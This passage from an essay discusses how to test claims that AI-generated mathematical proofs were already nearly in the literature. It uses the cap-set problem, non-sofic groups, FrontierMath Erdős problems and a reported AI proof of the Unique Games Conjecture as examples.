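A determined critic can say of almost any solved problem that the solution was already in the literature. One example is the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which Gowers uses as his standard for a truly surprising proof. Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach had posted the central method for a closely related problem only weeks earlier, and Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt then independently adapted it. The content gap was small if the cutoff date is just after the Croot–Lev–Pach paper, but enormous if it is one month earlier.

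A description that fits every solution gives us no information about any particular one. If critics can find predecessors for 95 per cent of solved problems, including those that everyone admires, then finding them for an AI's proof provides only −log₂ 0.95, or about 0.07 bits, of information. A useful check would be to give the critics a mixture of celebrated and routine proofs and see whether their verdicts differ.

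A critic who says the literature already nearly contained a solution has to name the earlier works, choose a cutoff date and state what a reader would still have had to supply, so that others can test the claim. For the non-sofic group, researchers could give Kun's paper and the paper by Kun and Thom to a model trained before August 2026 and ask it for a group that is not sofic. If the model often succeeded, the missing step was small. If it failed in hundreds of runs, although it could follow the finished proof, the two papers were not enough for a reader of that ability.

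Even a success would leave out the difficulty of choosing the papers, though a specialist in sofic groups would already know both.

Predictions made before a solution appears are better still, because hindsight cannot affect them. When Bloom chose the FrontierMath Erdős problems, he and Adamczewski wrote that a solution to any of them would, with high probability, contain important new ideas. GPT-6 Astra has since solved five, at least two of them by fairly elementary arguments, though an elementary argument can still contain a new idea. Once specialists have studied the five solutions, they can say how often the prediction was right. Before the next round, Bloom could also write down what he thinks is missing for each problem.

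Anyone who claims an idea is new should accept a similar risk. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, wrote that night that the paper "invents a completely new bizarre code" (quoted by her husband in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson 2026). She compared the code with two standard ones in the field and said it was neither.

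Her judgement was provisional, since almost nobody had understood any of the new proofs yet. She also still thought there might be a proof based on a more natural code, in which case the theorem was closer to the literature than this proof was. But her claim is specific enough that one earlier paper containing the same code would refute it.
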